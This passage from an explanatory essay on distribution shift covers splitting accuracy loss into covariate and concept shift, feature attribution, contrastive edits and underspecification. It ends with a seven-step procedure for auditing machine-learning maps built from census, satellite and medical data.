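The overall error rate rises from 14% to 36%. Cai and colleagues construct a shared mix that weights each type in proportion to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its shares in the two regions. Both types get 0.16, so the shared mix is half lowland and half highland. On that mix, the error rate is 20% in the training region and 30% in the new one. The rise from 20% to 30% is concept shift, because the inputs are the same. The rises from 14% to 20% and from 30% to 36% are covariate shift, because only the mix of villages changes. Covariate shift accounts for 12 of the 22 percentage points and concept shift for 10.

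The method trains a classifier to tell the training domain from the new one, much like the source test, because real inputs don't fall into two distinct types. It weights each example by the estimated probability that it came from the other domain, so the examples that the classifier can't confidently assign to either domain count the most.

Cai and colleagues applied this method to a model that predicts whether people are employed. They trained it on census data from West Virginia and deliberately left out education. Accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the loss to concept shift. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

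They then created covariate shift by choosing training data with too many young people. When the data contained nobody over 25, the model needed new examples of older people, and adding them raised its accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but rare, giving them more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Knowing the type of shift can therefore make an expensive survey unnecessary.

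The method can also use a network's learned features in place of the raw inputs. Cai and colleagues tried this on land-use classification from satellite images, training on images from before 2013 and testing on images from 2016 onwards. For an ordinary network, most of the drop in performance came from covariate shift, here a change in how common the learned features were. They also tested a network trained with DANN, which makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. This reduced the drop from covariate shift, but the drop from concept shift grew, and overall accuracy was no better.

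One possible reason is that some kinds of land use were more common in the new images. If the features have the same distribution in both periods but the outcome doesn't, the relationship between the features and the outcome must have changed. Removing every trace of the source from the features can therefore make this relationship less stable, even though the removal is meant to stabilize it.

The split needs outcomes from the new domain, where often nobody has collected them. It also compares the two relations only where their inputs overlap. If a classifier can tell which domain 99.9% of the examples came from, there is very little overlap, and the estimate of concept shift rests on a few unusual cases. Concept shift also does not show that a model used proxies. In West Virginia, the relation between employment and the remaining features was unstable because a cause was missing, and some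 of those features may well have been causes.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined five tabular data sets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that concept shift was the most common kind of shift and the main problem in 80% of 169 pairs of a training domain and a new one. Accuracy in the two domains was correlated only where covariate shift dominated, so the strong correlation across TableShift may partly reflect the kinds of shift in that benchmark. But frequent concept shift does not by itself justify using only causal features.

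*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) introduces SGShift, which looks for the smallest set of features whose role in the old model has to change to recover the accuracy lost under shift. A feature it selects may still affect the outcome in the same way as before. In the roads and lamps example, the best prediction changes from C/3 + 2S/3 in region A to 2C/3 + 2S/3 in region B. Only the weight on road access differs, so a method of this kind should select road access, even though roads affect wealth identically in both regions and the link that weakened is the one from wealth to lamps.

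### Feature importance and attribution maps

When only one trained model is available, a common approach is to rank its inputs by permutation importance, the shuffling measure that Meyer and Pebesma used to weight inputs. The result depends on which places are in the test. The table gives the increase in mean squared error from shuffling when the predictor fitted in region A, C/3 + 2S/3, is applied to villages from three regions.

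| Test villages | Shuffling road access | Shuffling brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Region A (a = 1, variance of C = 1) | 0.22 | 2.22 |
| Region B (a = 0.5, variance of C = 2) | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| Region with a = 0 and variance of C = 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

A random split of the training region would produce the first row, where brightness is ten times as important as road access. When region B is held out, brightness is less than twice as important as road access, although the model is the same. In the last region, brightness is pure noise, so shuffling it makes the predictions no worse and its importance is zero. The model's weight on brightness still harms the predictions there.

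Permutation importance measures how much an input contributes to a model's accuracy on a particular dataset. If an input's importance falls sharply between a random split and a held-out region, its relation to the outcome may be unstable. But an input can rank high without being a cause, as brightness does in region A.

Researchers often test image models with an attribution map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Zech and colleagues found the metal token this way. The method worked well because the token was a distinct object near the edge of the image. Attribution maps are much less informative about differences in scanners or image compression, which affect the whole image. Heat over the lungs could come from signs of pneumonia or from the way the scanner renders lungs. Similarly, heat over a roof in a satellite image doesn't show whether the network is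 responding to the metal, the size of the house or how the sensor records bright surfaces. Zech and colleagues call the available methods inexact for a network with almost seven million parameters.

### Edited inputs

A more direct way to measure a model's response is to change one thing in an input and keep the rest the same. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls this a contrastive evaluation. The researcher decides beforehand how the prediction should change. For instance, a wealth estimate for a village should hardly differ between two images from the same year, one taken before the rains and one after. If the estimates differ substantially, the model is using the colour of the fields.

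Such tests are good at detecting a response that should not be there. They are less suited to finding causes, because editing the data doesn't change the village itself. In region A, raising road access by one unit in the spreadsheet raises predicted wealth by a third of a unit. A real road of that size would raise wealth by one unit, which would raise brightness by one unit, so the prediction would also rise by one unit. The edit underestimates the road's effect because it leaves brightness unchanged.

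An edited image may also look unlike anything in the training data. If a researcher paints thatch over a metal roof and the wealth estimate drops sharply, the network may have learned to associate thatch with poverty, or it may be reacting to unfamiliar pixels. Pairs of real images avoid this problem, but they exist only for changes that someone has photographed.

### Equally accurate models that diverge

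Each of these tests examines one model or one set of inputs. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the same data and training method can produce many models with nearly the same accuracy in the training domain but very different accuracy elsewhere. They call this underspecification.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.1 per day both with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and with β = 0.6 and D = 2. The two models fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second only 1.5%. The starting values given to the fitting program can affect which model the researcher gets.

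D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data, where neighbouring variants are strongly correlated, as neighbouring places are. They built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure that differed only in the variant chosen to represent each correlated group. All did about equally well on British test data, but their results varied much more on non-British people. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two populations was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on the British data would have helped little in finding one that transferred.

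Geospatial data contains many groups of correlated inputs. If rainfall and elevation rise together throughout the training region, one model may rely on rainfall and another on elevation, with the same reported R². Their predictions would differ in a region where the wettest land is low.

The experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is easy to repeat, although they don't recommend any single remedy. A mapmaker can retrain a model several times, changing only the random seed or the choice among correlated inputs, and map where the predictions differ. This test doesn't require outcomes from the new region, and wherever two models disagree strongly, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence. If the source of an X-ray is the most useful signal in the training data, every retrained network may learn to use it and make the same mistake on X-rays from Indiana.

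### An order of work for auditing a map

Someone judging a finished map can start with the tests that need no new data and run the expensive ones only if necessary.

1. Establish what people will do with the map. If they intend to change one of the inputs, they need a trial, or a comparison with similar places where nobody intervened.
2. Train the simplest rivals on the same data: a model with only coordinates, one with placebo predictors and one that knows only the source. If the map's model barely beats them, its accuracy is not evidence that its inputs matter.
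3. Hold out whole regions, years or agencies, matching the gap between the training data and the intended use. Check the levels as well as the ranking, and if the map is supposed to follow change, test it on change.
4. Mark the area of applicability, then retrain the model several times and mark the places where its predictions diverge. The first map shows unfamiliar inputs, and the second can show trouble even among familiar ones.
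5. Measure the outcome at a small random sample of places in the new region. This is the only step that can detect concept shift there. If accuracy has fallen, split the loss before deciding whether to reweight the old data, add a missing input or pay for a larger survey.
6. Use invariant causal prediction, importance scores and edited inputs to look for an explanation. They work best when the inputs have names and there are several quite different domains, and an outside check should follow any cause they suggest.
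7. Repeat the sample whenever the institution behind the data changes its rules, its equipment or its software, even if the map still looks plausible.
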